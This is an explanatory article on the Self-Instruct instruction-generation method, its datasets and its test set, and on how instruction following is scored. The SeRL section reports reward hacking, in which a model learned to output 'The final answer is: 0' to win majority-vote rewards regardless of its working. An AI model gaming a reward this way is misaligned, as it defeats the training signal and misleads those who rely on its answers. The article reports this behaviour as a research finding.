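# Self-Instruct datasets and their use as instruction-following benchmarks

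## What instruction following is and how it is scored

Self-Instruct is a method for making training data by having a language model write both the instructions and their answers. Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Instruct* and released two collections with the paper. One has about 52,000 instructions that GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI, generated for training. The other has 252 instructions that some of the authors wrote by hand for testing. Other researchers adopted the 252 as a general test of how well a model follows instructions, and some still reported scores on them in 2026.

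### From predicting text to following instructions

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing, much of it from the internet, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word). Nothing in this stage, called pretraining, teaches the model to respond to a request with an answer. In *OpenAI says its making progress on "The Alignment Problem"* (Kahn, 2022), Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, gave the example of a user who types "Please explain the moon landing to a six-year old". GPT-3 may well continue with similar requests, such as one to explain the big bang to a six-year-old. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike said this happens because the model is "trying to guess a pattern if this was text on a random webpage". Wang, Kordi and colleagues saw something similar when they gave untuned GPT-3 only a task description.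 It usually produced irrelevant and repetitive text, and it did not stop when it should have.

Users could get around the problem by putting a few solved examples before the request to show the pattern. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) tried to make such examples unnecessary through instruction tuning, which means further training a pretrained model on many tasks phrased as instructions. They took 62 existing language-processing datasets and wrote ten templates for each, so that a dataset of labelled film reviews became a set of questions about whether a review is positive or negative. Then they trained a 137-billion-parameter model on the mixture. To check that its learning generalized beyond the training tasks, they grouped the datasets into twelve clusters by task type and tested the model only on clusters left out of training. Without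 solved examples, the tuned model beat the larger GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets.

In a follow-up experiment, they trained the model on the same inputs and outputs but removed the instructions. It did substantially worse on new tasks, so practice at many tasks does not by itself explain the gain. In another experiment, instruction tuning made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. They suggested that learning the training tasks may have used up the small models' capacity.

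OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes this general kind of tuning as a way to "unlock" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that users found hard to draw out. OpenAI's tuning used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in pretraining. Instruction tuning is now part of what developers call post-training. Wang's *Scalable Data Paradigms for Steering General-Purpose Language Models* (2025) uses that term for everything that steers a model after pretraining.

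Four words recur in this literature, and Wang, Kordi and colleagues define them as follows. An instruction $I_t$ describes a task $t$ in ordinary language. An input $X$ is the material to which the instruction applies, and an output $Y$ is the answer. An instance is one input together with its output, and a task has one or more of them. The model $M$ should then satisfy

$$M(I_t, X_{t,i}) = Y_{t,i}$$

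for every instance $i$. The line between instruction and input is loose. "Write an essay about school safety" is a complete instruction with an empty input, but someone could equally write "Write an essay about the following topic" and supply "school safety" as the input. The equals sign is looser still. It suits a task with one right answer, whereas for the essay, $Y$ is one acceptable answer among a great many, and most of the trouble with scoring starts there.

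### The data available in late 2022

Researchers outside the large companies had plenty of instruction data by 2022, but most of it came from language-processing research. *Super-NaturalInstructions* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2022) contains 1,616 tasks from 88 contributors. Each task has a written definition, examples of right and wrong answers, and a pool of instances. Contributors drew on public datasets, annotations left over from crowdsourcing projects, and small synthetic puzzles such as finding the longest palindrome in a string. The organisers set aside 154 tasks for testing, 119 of them in English, and sampled up to 100 instances from each. The English test tasks include entailment (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), keyword tagging, grammar correction and title writing. Wang, Mishra and colleagues acknowledged that the collection leans toward short responses.

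*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI made InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions. OpenAI used requests that customers had typed into its interface and others that hired contractors wrote. About 40 contractors wrote example answers for some 13,000 prompts and ranked competing answers for 33,000. OpenAI trained GPT-3 to imitate the written answers, trained another model to predict the rankings, and then tuned GPT-3 to produce answers with high predicted rankings.

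The customers' requests were quite unlike the public tasks. About 57% were for open-ended generation or brainstorming, and about 18% were for classification or question answering. Ouyang and colleagues also trained GPT-3 on two public collections, the one from Wei, Bosma and colleagues and another called T0. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to those of the resulting models 78% and 79% of the time, respectively. That comparison favours InstructGPT somewhat, because the test prompts came from the same source as its training prompts, but this does not affect the difference in the mix of tasks. OpenAI kept the prompts private.

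An academic group that wanted to build a general assistant therefore lacked varied instructions to train on and realistic ones to test on. Wang, Kordi and colleagues supplied both. For training, GPT-3 generated instructions starting from 175 hand-written seed tasks, and a program filtered out the bad and repetitive ones, leaving 52,445 instructions with 82,439 instances. For testing, a few of the researchers thought of settings where people might use a language model, such as email and social media, and wrote 252 instructions with one instance each.

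Both collections are called Self-Instruct, and readers often have to work out which one a paper means. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang et al., 2023) lists only "Self-instruct" among existing instruction-following benchmarks. *HELM Instruct* (Zhang, Mai et al., 2024) specifies that it uses the manually curated instructions. It is safest to call the generated training collection "Self-Instruct data" and the 252 test instructions the "Self-Instruct test set". The test set also appears in the literature as SelfInst, Self-Instruct Eval and User-Oriented-Instructions-252. A group that reports training and testing on Self-Instruct is normally not testing on its training data.

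### Word overlap with a reference

A program can check whether a model has labelled a review correctly, but it can't check an email the same way because thousands of different emails would be acceptable. Researchers mainly score open-ended answers by word overlap with a reference answer, human ratings, pairwise preference, or a model acting as judge.

The usual overlap score is ROUGE-L, which Chin-Yew Lin published in 2004 as part of a package for evaluating summaries. It rests on the longest common subsequence (LCS) of two texts, the longest series of words that occurs in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For a response of $m$ words and a reference of $n$ words,

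$$P = \frac{\text{LCS}}{m}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{LCS}}{n}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R} = \frac{2\,\text{LCS}}{m+n}.$$

Precision $P$ is the share of the response that matches the reference, recall $R$ is the share of the reference that the response covers, and $F_1$ combines them. Papers usually report $F_1$ multiplied by 100.

Suppose the instruction is to write an email subject line about a rescheduled meeting, and the reference is "Team meeting moved to Friday afternoon", which has six words. A model responds "The meeting is now on Friday afternoon", which has seven. The longest common subsequence is "meeting Friday afternoon", so $P = 3/7$, $R = 3/6$ and $F_1 = 6/13$, or about 0.46. The response "Team meeting moved to Monday afternoon" shares five words in order with the reference and scores 0.83, although it gives the wrong day.

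Wang, Mishra and colleagues chose ROUGE-L because they needed one number for very different tasks. When both the reference and the response are a single word, ROUGE-L is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise, which is the same as accuracy. They also asked crowdworkers how often a model's answer was at least as good as the reference. Across several models, the human results and ROUGE-L had a correlation of 0.998. This correlation compares averages over a whole collection of mostly short answers, so it is good evidence that ROUGE-L ranks models correctly on those 119 tasks but fairly weak evidence about emails and essays. They found exceptions even within the collection, such as grammar correction, where a model can get a high score by copying the faulty sentence unchanged.

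Answer length also makes these scores harder to interpret. A model that reproduces the six-word subject line perfectly and then adds 54 more words has a recall of 1 but a precision of 0.1, so its score falls to 0.18. GPT-3 scored 6.8 on the 119 tasks when Wang, Kordi and colleagues gave it only the task definition. It had scored 45.0 when Wang, Mishra and colleagues gave it the definition and two solved examples. Some of that gap is probably due to GPT-3 continuing past the end of its answer, since solved examples also show a model how long an answer should be.

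A more serious problem with open-ended requests is that one reference answer can't represent all good answers. Zhang and colleagues imagine an instruction that asks for a weekend activity, with a reference answer about sports. A model that recommends dinner with friends would get a very low score even though its answer is good.

### Human ratings and win rates

People can recognise a good answer that looks nothing like the reference. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors grade each response from 1 to 7 for overall quality and answer a series of yes-or-no questions about it, including whether it satisfied a constraint in the instruction, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Wang, Kordi and colleagues used four grades, from A (valid and satisfying) to D (irrelevant or invalid). Zhang and colleagues scored helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness separately, each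 from 1 to 5, because a long, detailed answer and a short, efficient one can each be better in different ways.

Ratings like these take time and money. Zhang and colleagues paid $0.76 per response, before fees, for two people's ratings on one crowdsourcing platform. At that price, rating one model's responses to the 252 test instructions would cost about $190, which is affordable once but less so for a group comparing dozens of training runs.

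In pairwise preference, the judge sees two responses to the same instruction and picks the better one. The summary figure is the win rate, the share of instructions on which the judge prefers model A to a comparison model B:

$$\text{win rate of A against B} = \frac{\text{number of instructions on which A's response is preferred}}{\text{number of instructions}}.$$

The win rate depends on how researchers count ties. If A wins 40 comparisons out of 100, loses 30 and ties 30, its win rate is 40% by this formula, 57% if the researchers drop the ties, and 55% if they count each tie as half a win.

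The choice of comparison model matters as much. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT to GPT-3 in 85% of cases. They preferred it in 71% of cases when GPT-3 had some examples in its prompt, and in 73% against a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the contractors' written answers. A win rate therefore can't be interpreted without knowing the comparison model, and papers that use different comparison models don't produce comparable win rates. Zhang and colleagues also object that a win rate doesn't measure how good the winner is. A model can beat a weak comparison model most of the time and still make things up in half its answers.

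Human judges also disagree with each other. The contractors who produced InstructGPT's training data agreed on about 73% of comparisons, and a group who had not worked on that data agreed on about 77%. It would be unreasonable to expect an automatic judge to match one person much more often than another person does.

### Model judges

A model judge is a language model that scores or compares responses in place of a human. In a systematic study, Zheng and colleagues distinguished three forms. In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers and picks one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it scores one answer. In reference-guided grading, it also sees a model solution, which can help a great deal when a question has a right answer. On a small set of mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials without a reference and in 3 of 20 with one.

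The number of pairwise comparisons grows quickly with the number of models. Comparing 20 models with each other takes 190 pairings, whereas comparing each with one fixed opponent takes 20. Single-answer grading needs no pairings, but Zheng and colleagues warned that it may miss small differences and that its scores may shift when the judge model changes.

Their main result was that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, the same level at which humans agreed with each other. Model judges have biases, including one toward long answers, but a cheap judge that agreed with humans roughly as often as they agreed with each other was enough to change how people ran these tests. The agreement is better for averages than for single answers. Zhang and colleagues compared GPT-4's ratings with those of two groups of human raters and found correlations of 0.66 and 0.56 on individual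 responses. When they first averaged the ratings over whole test sets, the correlations rose to 0.85 and 0.90. A GPT-4 score averaged over a few hundred instructions is thus a decent substitute for a human one, but its rating of any single response is much less reliable.

Many researchers have since switched to judging responses against a rubric, a list of criteria that a response should meet. *RubricEval* (2026) tests how accurately model judges apply individual criteria in instruction following. GPT-4o, which many benchmarks use as their judge, scored only 55.97% on the harder part of that test. Human preference remains an important reference for validating automatic judges, according to *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026).

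## The Self-Instruct method and its 52,000 generated instructions

GPT-3 generated the instructions, inputs and outputs in the Self-Instruct data. People supplied 175 seed tasks, four prompt templates and some rules for filtering out bad text. Wang, Kordi and colleagues then trained GPT-3 on the result, which explains the "self" in the name. GPT-3 could learn from its own writing because it could already do many tasks when its prompt contained solved examples, and the researchers used such prompts to generate the data. Training then taught the model to do similar tasks without examples in the prompt.

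### New instructions from old ones

Each seed task consists of one instruction and one instance. Wang, Kordi and colleagues wrote the seeds with their labmates at the University of Washington, without consulting existing datasets. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a short list of possible labels, and the other 150 are more open. The researchers wanted varied seeds because the examples in a prompt influence what GPT-3 writes next. For instance, coding tasks in the prompt make new coding tasks more likely.

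The 175 seed instructions form the starting pool. At each step, a program picks eight instructions from the pool, six from the seeds and two from GPT-3's earlier output to add variety. It puts them in a numbered list under the line "Come up with a series of tasks". The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list until it stops by itself, reaches the length limit or gets to task 16. One request can therefore produce up to seven new instructions. Any that pass the filters go into the pool, where later prompts can use them as examples.

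Untuned GPT-3's habit of answering a request with more requests, a nuisance to users, is exactly what the researchers want here.

### Inputs and outputs

An instruction such as "Detect if the Reddit thread contains hate speech" needs a thread and an answer before it can be used for training. Before generating these, the researchers use GPT-3 to label whether each new instruction is a classification task. The prompt contains 31 seed instructions with the correct labels, 12 "yes" and 19 "no". "Select the oldest person from the list" counts as classification, but "Rank these countries by their population" does not.

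For tasks other than classification, Self-Instruct uses an input-first approach. Given solved examples of other tasks, GPT-3 writes an input if the instruction needs one, and then writes the output.

Generating the input first gives lopsided data for classification tasks. When asked for examples of grammar error detection, GPT-3 usually wrote a grammatical sentence as the input, so the answer was usually that there was no error. A model trained on such examples could do well by giving that answer every time. Wang, Kordi and colleagues switched to an output-first order for classification, in which GPT-3 lists the possible labels and then writes an input to fit each one, so the rarer answers appear too. One solved example in the prompt, about spotting promotional emails, pairs the label "Promotion" with a message about an amazing new sale and "Not Promotion" with a friendly offer of help. Output-first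 generation wouldn't suit an essay or a poem, because there is no short list of possible outputs to start from.

A program then removes exact duplicates, instances with the same input but different outputs, and instances whose output merely repeats the input. It also drops very long or very short instructions, but it does not check whether the answers are right.

### What the 0.7 filter measures

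The filter that does most to shape the collection compares instructions with each other. A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. (A separate rule excludes instructions with words like "image" or "graph", since GPT-3 could only handle text.)

Suppose the pool contains "Write a short poem about the sea" and GPT-3 generates "Write a short story about the sea". Both have seven words, and six of them match in order, so

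$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 6}{7 + 7} \approx 0.86,$$

and the filter rejects the story. Now suppose the pool contains "Classify the sentiment of this tweet" and the new instruction is "Classify the topic of this article". Both have six words and share four, "classify the of this", so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 4}{6 + 6} \approx 0.67,$$

and the new instruction passes.

The filter keeps both classification instructions because their wording differs enough, although the difference between sentiment and topic would be a sensible reason to keep them. If the new instruction had been "Classify the topic of this tweet", it would have scored 0.83 and been rejected, even though the task would still have been topic classification. Conversely, "Is this tweet positive or negative?" sets the same task as "Classify the sentiment of this tweet", but the two share only "this tweet" and score 0.33, so both can enter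 the pool.

If a new instruction copies an old one of $n$ words but replaces $k$ of them with new words, the score is $1 - k/n$. The copy passes when more than 30% of the words change. A 16-word instruction, about the average length in the collection, needs at least five changed words.

The filter tends to reject instructions that add only a small constraint to an existing one. "Write a short poem about the sea in French" asks for a very different response from the original seven-word instruction, but it scores 0.88 and is rejected. When extra words extend an instruction from $n$ words to $m$, the score is $2n/(n+m)$, which falls below 0.7 only when $m$ is more than about $1.86n$. The seven-word poem instruction would therefore need at least seven more words to count as new. The score also doesn't measure difficulty. "Name a colour" and "Prove Fermat's last theorem" have no words in common,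 so the filter would treat them as equally worthwhile additions.

Later researchers have tried to separate wording from meaning. *Self-Foveate* (2025) measures the variety of generated instructions with both a word-overlap score and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. *From REAL to SYNTHETIC* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) used embeddings to remove repeats from a large collection of human requests, grouping those whose similarity exceeded 0.85 and keeping one from each group. An embedding filter would probably catch the reworded sentiment question that ROUGE-L misses. But it might well reject the French poem too, because the subject is the same, so it doesn't solve the problem with constraints. Word overlap is still used to measure variety. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) computes ROUGE-L among a model's answers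 and reports one minus the average as their diversity.

The filter is also wasteful. According to *SeDi-Instruct* (Kim, Kim and Lee, 2025), the method has to generate about 24,000 instructions to keep 10,000, so it discards some 58%. This share rises as the pool grows, because each new instruction is compared with more existing ones. Kim and colleagues raised the similarity limit to 0.85, which cut the discarded share to roughly 20%, and compensated for the extra repetition by putting dissimilar instructions together in each training batch. They also criticize the method for having no real quality check beyond similarity, so wrong answers stay in.

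### Size, variety and quality

The final dataset contains 52,445 instructions, which average 15.9 words, and about 22% of them are classification tasks. It has 82,439 instances, or roughly 1.6 per instruction, and 44% of the instances have an empty input. Outputs average 18.9 words. OpenAI charged around \$600 for the generation, which paid for about 30 million tokens at the price then of \$0.02 per thousand. That is a little over a cent for each instruction kept.

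To show that the instructions were varied, Wang, Kordi and colleagues used a grammar parser to find the main verb of each instruction and its direct object, such as "write" and "story" in "Write a story with three characters". About half of the instructions, 26,559, had such a pair. The 20 most common verbs, each with its four most common objects, accounted for only 14% of the whole collection, so GPT-3 did not just produce thousands of versions of a few requests. The researchers also compared each instruction with its most similar seed instruction and found that a good number had little overlap with any seed.

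The variety of verb-object pairs is decent evidence of varied topics and phrasing, but it does not measure constraints. "Write a story" and "Write a story in exactly fifty words without any adjectives" both reduce to "write" and "story". A collection could have thousands of different pairs and still rarely limit the format, style or length of the response.

Some evidence also suggests that the seeds and the prompt determine much of the output, whichever model is used. Roy, Ray and colleagues (2025), in *REFINE-AF*, used the same 175 seeds, the same mix of six human and two generated examples, and the same 0.7 limit with three smaller models: two versions of Meta's Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. Each model generated 15,000 instructions. The ROUGE-L score between each instruction and its closest match in the Self-Instruct data averaged about 0.62, so a typical new instruction was close to counting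 as a repeat of something GPT-3 had written. Roy and colleagues took the resemblance as a sign that small models can write good instructions, but it could equally mean that the method keeps producing similar instructions. The scores are weak evidence for either reading, because almost any short instruction will have a fairly close match among 52,445 others.

For quality, one of the researchers behind Self-Instruct checked a random sample of 200 instructions with one instance each:

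| Question | Share answered "yes" |
|---|---|
| Does the instruction describe a valid task? | 92% |
| Does the input suit the instruction? | 79% |
| Is the output correct and acceptable? | 58% |
| Are all three in order? | 54% |

The last figure comes from a sample of 200, so it could easily be off by seven points in either direction. Even so, close to half of the training examples have something wrong with them, and GPT-3 was much better at generating tasks than at completing them.

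Some of the published failures are strange. GPT-3 answered "What is your salary?" with Python code that returns a stored salary. Another of its instructions was "The house on fire! go!", and the output recommended fetching a pan of water from the kitchen. A third asked for a story of at least ten sentences, each based on a word picked at random from a list, but GPT-3 never supplied the list. It wrote a long story anyway, and the checker accepted the output but marked the input as invalid. Some of the successes involve constraints. One instruction asked for a description of a favourite video game using only verbs, and GPT-3 described The Legend of Zelda as "Explore, fight, solve, upgrade, repeat".

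Wang, Kordi and colleagues argued that flawed examples are still useful because most have the right format or are partly correct, so a model can still learn from them what a response should look like. To measure the effect of the errors, they had a newer InstructGPT model rewrite every output, trained GPT-3 on the corrected data, and had people rate its responses to the 252 test instructions. This model did 10% better than the one trained on the original data.

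### GPT-3 after training on its own output

The researchers trained GPT-3 on the collection through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which cost another \$338. They varied the layout of the examples, for instance by putting "Task:" before only some instructions, so that the model would not depend on one format. Then they tested it on the 119 English test tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions. The prompts gave the models the task definition but no solved examples.

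| Model | Instruction data used in training | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | None | 6.8 |
| GPT-3 | T0's training data | 37.9 |
| GPT-3 | Self-Instruct data | 39.9 |
| InstructGPT-001 | OpenAI's private data | 40.8 |
| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | Super-NaturalInstructions training tasks and Self-Instruct data | 51.6 |

The rise from 6.8 to 39.9 on ROUGE-L is the paper's best-known result. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes it as a 33% absolute improvement. A gain of 33 ROUGE-L points doesn't mean the model completed 33% more tasks, and it probably overstates how much the model learned. T5-LM, an untuned model with about a sixteenth as many parameters as GPT-3, scored 25.7 on the same tasks. GPT-3 can hardly have been that much less capable. More likely, it scored low because it kept writing after the answer.

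The experiments on data size fit this explanation. On Super-NaturalInstructions, the score stopped improving after only hundreds of generated instructions, but on the 252 test instructions it kept improving until about 16,000. A few hundred examples are enough to teach a model to give a short answer and stop, but are unlikely to teach it many new tasks.

The comparison with T0's training data is more informative. Other researchers had tuned T0 on data from PromptSource, a public collection that took a great deal of human labour. The Self-Instruct researchers trained the same GPT-3 model on 50,000 instances of that data, so the two versions differed mainly in their training data. The version trained on the data GPT-3 generated scored two points higher. Adding the Self-Instruct data to the human-made training tasks of Super-NaturalInstructions also raised the score by about two points. These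 gains are modest, but the generated data took almost no human labour and had errors in nearly half of its examples.

InstructGPT-001 scored less than a point higher than GPT-3 trained on GPT-3's own output. Wang, Kordi and colleagues chose this early version of InstructGPT because OpenAI had trained it to imitate human answers, which made it the closest match to their own model. They left later versions out of this test because those had probably been trained on users' requests that included the test tasks.

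Language models do best with the kinds of text common in pretraining, and a model that writes its own training data will tend to write more of the same. The Self-Instruct paper therefore warns that the method may mostly help with familiar requests, with "brittleness with respect to uncommon and creative instructions". The Super-NaturalInstructions result can't show whether this happened, because it is an average over standard research tasks.

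They were also concerned that the method might work best for large models. When Roy and colleagues trained the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on 15,000 instructions it had generated, it scored only 6.0 on the same 119 tasks, lower than GPT-3 scored before any tuning. The low score may again come from answers that run on too long, so it is weak evidence about what the smaller model had learned.

### The method in 2025 and 2026

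In the original Self-Instruct work, GPT-3 generated the instruction data and was then trained on it. Wang, Kordi and colleagues used this to distinguish their work from Unnatural Instructions, a parallel project that generated its data with a model OpenAI had already tuned. Recent descriptions often present Self-Instruct as distillation instead. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, cites it as a demonstration that smaller open models can learn from data written entirely by a stronger, proprietary one. That description fits many of the projects that followed Self-Instruct, such as Alpaca, a small model that Stanford researchers trained on 52,000 instructions from a newer OpenAI model.

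Few researchers now run the original procedure unchanged to produce a general training set. It is still used as a component of larger systems and as a baseline for new methods. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026), for instance, has a baseline in which a model receives a few seed examples and writes more of the same style and difficulty.

Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SeRL*, show how much of the 2022 Self-Instruct method can be reused in a newer one. To simulate training a model in a field where data is scarce, they used 500 problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics. They trained the model with reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

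The generation step is almost the same as the original. The prompt lists eight numbered problems under the line "Come up with a series of tasks", and the model writes the next one. But a quarter of the examples are seeds and the rest are the model's own, roughly the reverse of the original mix. The model keeps generating problems throughout training, so including more of its recent ones in the prompt should make new problems better match its current ability. The method keeps the 0.7 limit on ROUGE-L and the filters for keywords and length.

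At this step, the original method has the model write an answer for training. Fang and colleagues instead have it attempt each problem 16 times and treat the most common answer as correct. Suppose ten attempts end in 24, four in 12 and two in 48. The ten that reached 24 get a reward of 1, and the other six get 0. They also use the vote to measure difficulty, keeping a problem only if the most common answer's share is between 0.2 and 0.8. Here the share is 10/16, or about 0.63, so they keep the problem. They would drop it as too easy if 15 attempts had agreed, or as too hard if no answer had appeared more than three times.

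After three rounds of SeRL, Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, had improved from 47.6% to 52.6% on a test of 500 MATH problems. The same model reached 49.7% after training on 7,500 human-written problems with the true answers. The comparison isn't quite even, since that training lasted only one round, and SeRL was at 48.6% after one round. Still, the result is impressive for a method that started from 500 problems and used no answer key. Rounds four to six brought no clear further improvement.

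They then removed the filters one at a time. Without the ROUGE-L filter, the final score was 48.8%, so limiting repeated wording does help. Without the difficulty filter, it was 11.6%. The model had started to end its solutions with "The final answer is: 0", even when its working had reached the right result. If all 16 attempts end in 0, they agree and earn the full reward. The ROUGE-L filter could not prevent this because the problems were different enough from each other, but many were too hard for the vote to give a reliable answer.

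SeRL's vote needs a single final answer, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't work for writing tasks. *CoT-Self-Instruct* (Yu, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) covers both kinds of task. The model analyses the seed examples and plans a new instruction before writing it. Across four tests of mathematics and science, a model trained on the resulting data averaged 53.0%, against 42.7% for the standard method. Most of the improvement came from better answers. Keeping the standard instructions but letting the model reason through its answers raised the average to 49.5%, and the better instructions added the other 3.5 points. On two benchmarks of open-ended requests, the planned instructions led to an average win rate of 53.9%, compared with 47.4% for the standard method and 46.8% for requests from real users.

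Other researchers have changed where the instructions come from. Zhu and colleagues argue that methods that start from seeds inevitably produce a narrow range of instructions, and they generate theirs from web pages by imagining a person who might need help with each page. *DS²-Instruct* (2026) produces instructions for specialised fields without any seeds. Evol-Instruct, an earlier, influential variant, has a model rewrite existing instructions to make them harder.

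*Autodata* (Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) points out that Self-Instruct and several of its descendants have no direct control over difficulty. In the paper's own version, Agentic Self-Instruct, one model uses a source document to write a question and a rubric for scoring the answers. A weak model with 4 billion parameters and a strong one with 397 billion then try to answer it. For questions about computer science papers, the system accepts a question only if the strong model scores at least 0.65, the weak one scores below 0.5, and the gap is at least 0.2. Otherwise, it sends feedback to the model that wrote the question, which tries again with a different angle. For legal documents, a model judge decides whether the question is suitable, without fixed score thresholds.

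| Source of questions | Method | Weak model | Strong model | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer science papers | CoT-Self-Instruct | 0.677 | 0.696 | 0.019 |
| Computer science papers | Agentic Self-Instruct | 0.458 | 0.772 | 0.314 |
| Legal documents | CoT-Self-Instruct | 0.159 | 0.717 | 0.558 |
| Legal documents | Agentic Self-Instruct | 0.283 | 0.698 | 0.415 |

The gap also matters for testing. A model almost a hundred times larger did barely better on the ordinary computer science questions, so a test made of them would have had almost no ability to separate better models from worse ones. The first attempts tended to be broad questions about a paper's main idea, and in 80% of the failed rounds the problem was that the question was too easy. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average.

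The legal questions, by contrast, were so hard that the weak model often scored zero on every attempt. This left reinforcement learning no differences in score to learn from, so the system had to make the questions easier. Kulikov and colleagues then trained the weak model on 2,800 legal questions from each method and tested it on 500 others written independently of both. It scored 0.377 after training on the CoT-Self-Instruct questions and 0.441 after training on the adjusted ones, while the strong model scored 0.404 without such training.

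## The 252 hand-written test instructions

Wang and colleagues considered research tasks like those in Super-NaturalInstructions "skewed toward classification". A model could score well on these tasks by labelling sentence pairs and still be unable to write a usable email. Some of the researchers therefore wrote a second test based on requests ordinary users might make.

### Apps as a source of ideas

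Self-Instruct built its test set by first listing areas where a language model could be useful, including email, social media, productivity tools, entertainment and programming, and then writing instructions for each. Each instruction has one instance, whose output serves as the reference answer. The released file also lists the app or website that inspired each item. Amazon, Netflix, Spotify and Overleaf, an online editor for scientific documents, have five items each. The 252 instructions therefore come from far fewer apps and websites, although the items for one app can differ a lot. One Overleaf item asks for a guide to uploading a bibliography, and another asks for code that draws a chess position.

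The researchers varied the style and format. Some instructions are long and others short, and the inputs and answers include bullet points, tables, code and equations. One item is only a question about how to pronounce the Chinese character 好. Another contains a long message from someone on a road trip in New Zealand whose friend won't talk, and who wants advice on parting without hurt feelings.

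One drawback of basing the items on apps is that some require information a language model can't look up by itself. One is a request for links to Spotify playlists that suit a mood, and another is for a table comparing a set of pens with similar products by price and customer rating. GPT-3 had no web access, so it could only recall such details or make them up. A response with convincing fake links might well get a better grade than one saying that the model can't provide any.

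### Sample items, from easy to hard

One of the simplest items asks for a questionnaire to help hotel guests write reviews. It sets about two conditions: the response must be a questionnaire, and the questions must be useful for a hotel review. It doesn't specify a length or tone. The version of GPT-3 that Wang and colleagues trained on the Self-Instruct data wrote a single question about front desk service, with four possible answers. The response got a C, the second-lowest of four grades. A questionnaire normally has more than one question, so the model failed to meet a requirement that the instruction left unstated.

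Another item explains that a user story is an informal description of a software feature from the user's point of view, and asks for one about Gmail. This sets roughly three conditions, on form, point of view and subject. In the reference answer, a user wants to recover a forgotten password. The tuned GPT-3 got an A for a story about a user who wants to send emails, attach files and search an inbox. The two answers share little beyond their opening words, so their word overlap would have been low. A stricter rater might have objected that the model described three features when the definition mentions one.

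In the colour item, the task is to match a description, a light red with a medium light shade of pink, with a colour code in CSS, the language that controls how web pages look. The reference is #DB7093, a muted pink. The tuned GPT-3's answer, #ff66cc, is brighter and more purple, and got a B. Many codes would fit such a vague description, so requiring an exact match with the reference would be unreasonable.

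A much harder item asks for a translation of a logical formula into ordinary language:

$$\exists x\, \forall y\, (\text{soldier}(x) \rightarrow \text{general}(x, y))$$

Again the only condition is that the sentence should mean the same as the formula. The formula means that there is someone, $x$, such that for every person $y$, if $x$ is a soldier then $x$ is the general of $y$. The tuned GPT-3 wrote "There exists a soldier such that for every general, he is a general", which earned a C. This implies that a soldier exists. The formula doesn't, because anyone who isn't a soldier makes the "if" part false and therefore the formula true. The model also turned "every person" into "every general".

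The last example asks the model to make a sentence alliterate by replacing words with synonyms. For "David wears a hat everyday", the reference answer is "David dons a derby daily". Every replacement must keep the meaning and start with the right letter, which is harder than meeting either condition alone. The tuned GPT-3 repeated the sentence almost unchanged and got a D.

In these examples, the difficulty depends more on knowledge and reasoning than on the number of conditions. Some other items do set more. One asks for a Twitter biography of a person called Jane. The input specifies that she is an architect, that she is interested in technology, that the text should be in the first person and that its tone should be casual. Anyone counting conditions has to decide whether to include those in the input as well as those in the instruction. (InFoBench, a later benchmark, broke all 252 items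 into separate requirements.)

The reference answers do not always meet the conditions in their instructions. Jane's biography leaves out her name and has her call herself "a kind of architect". Another reference answer, for a tweet about summer internships that had to open with a link to Halloween, is almost 400 characters long, although Twitter's ordinary limit was 280. The reference answers would therefore be a poor standard for checking whether a response meets every condition.

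### Two raters and four grades

Wang and colleagues did not think a program could score such a mixed set, and they doubted that ordinary crowdworkers could judge code or a translation from logic. Instead, two co-authors who had helped write the instructions rated the responses. They agreed on standards beforehand, then rated every response independently. They saw the reference answer next to each response, but the responses were in random order without the models' names.

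A response rated A is valid and satisfying, and one rated B is acceptable but has minor errors. A C response is relevant but has significant errors, such as irrelevant text after a correct answer. A D response is irrelevant or invalid.

Small differences between answers could change the grade. One item asks for the rest of an aphorism that begins "two things are infinite". A model that answered "the universe and human stupidity" got a B. Another put the same words in a full sentence, credited Albert Einstein, and got an A. A third gave the same correct words but then kept repeating an unrelated line, and got a C.

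To measure how well the raters agreed, the researchers used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of responses on which the raters agreed, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would have agreed if each had assigned grades at random in their usual proportions. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.58 for the four grades and 0.75 for the simpler question of whether a response was acceptable (A or B). The main text gives the first figure as 0.57, a negligible difference.

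The published grades cover 2,016 responses from eight models, and 54% of the grades are an A or a B. If the other rater was about equally generous, a kappa of 0.75 means that the two agreed about 88% of the time on whether a response was acceptable. By the same reasoning, they gave exactly the same grade about 70% of the time. The Spearman correlation between their grades, which takes into account that A is closer to B than to D, was 0.81, so most of their disagreements were probably between neighbouring grades.

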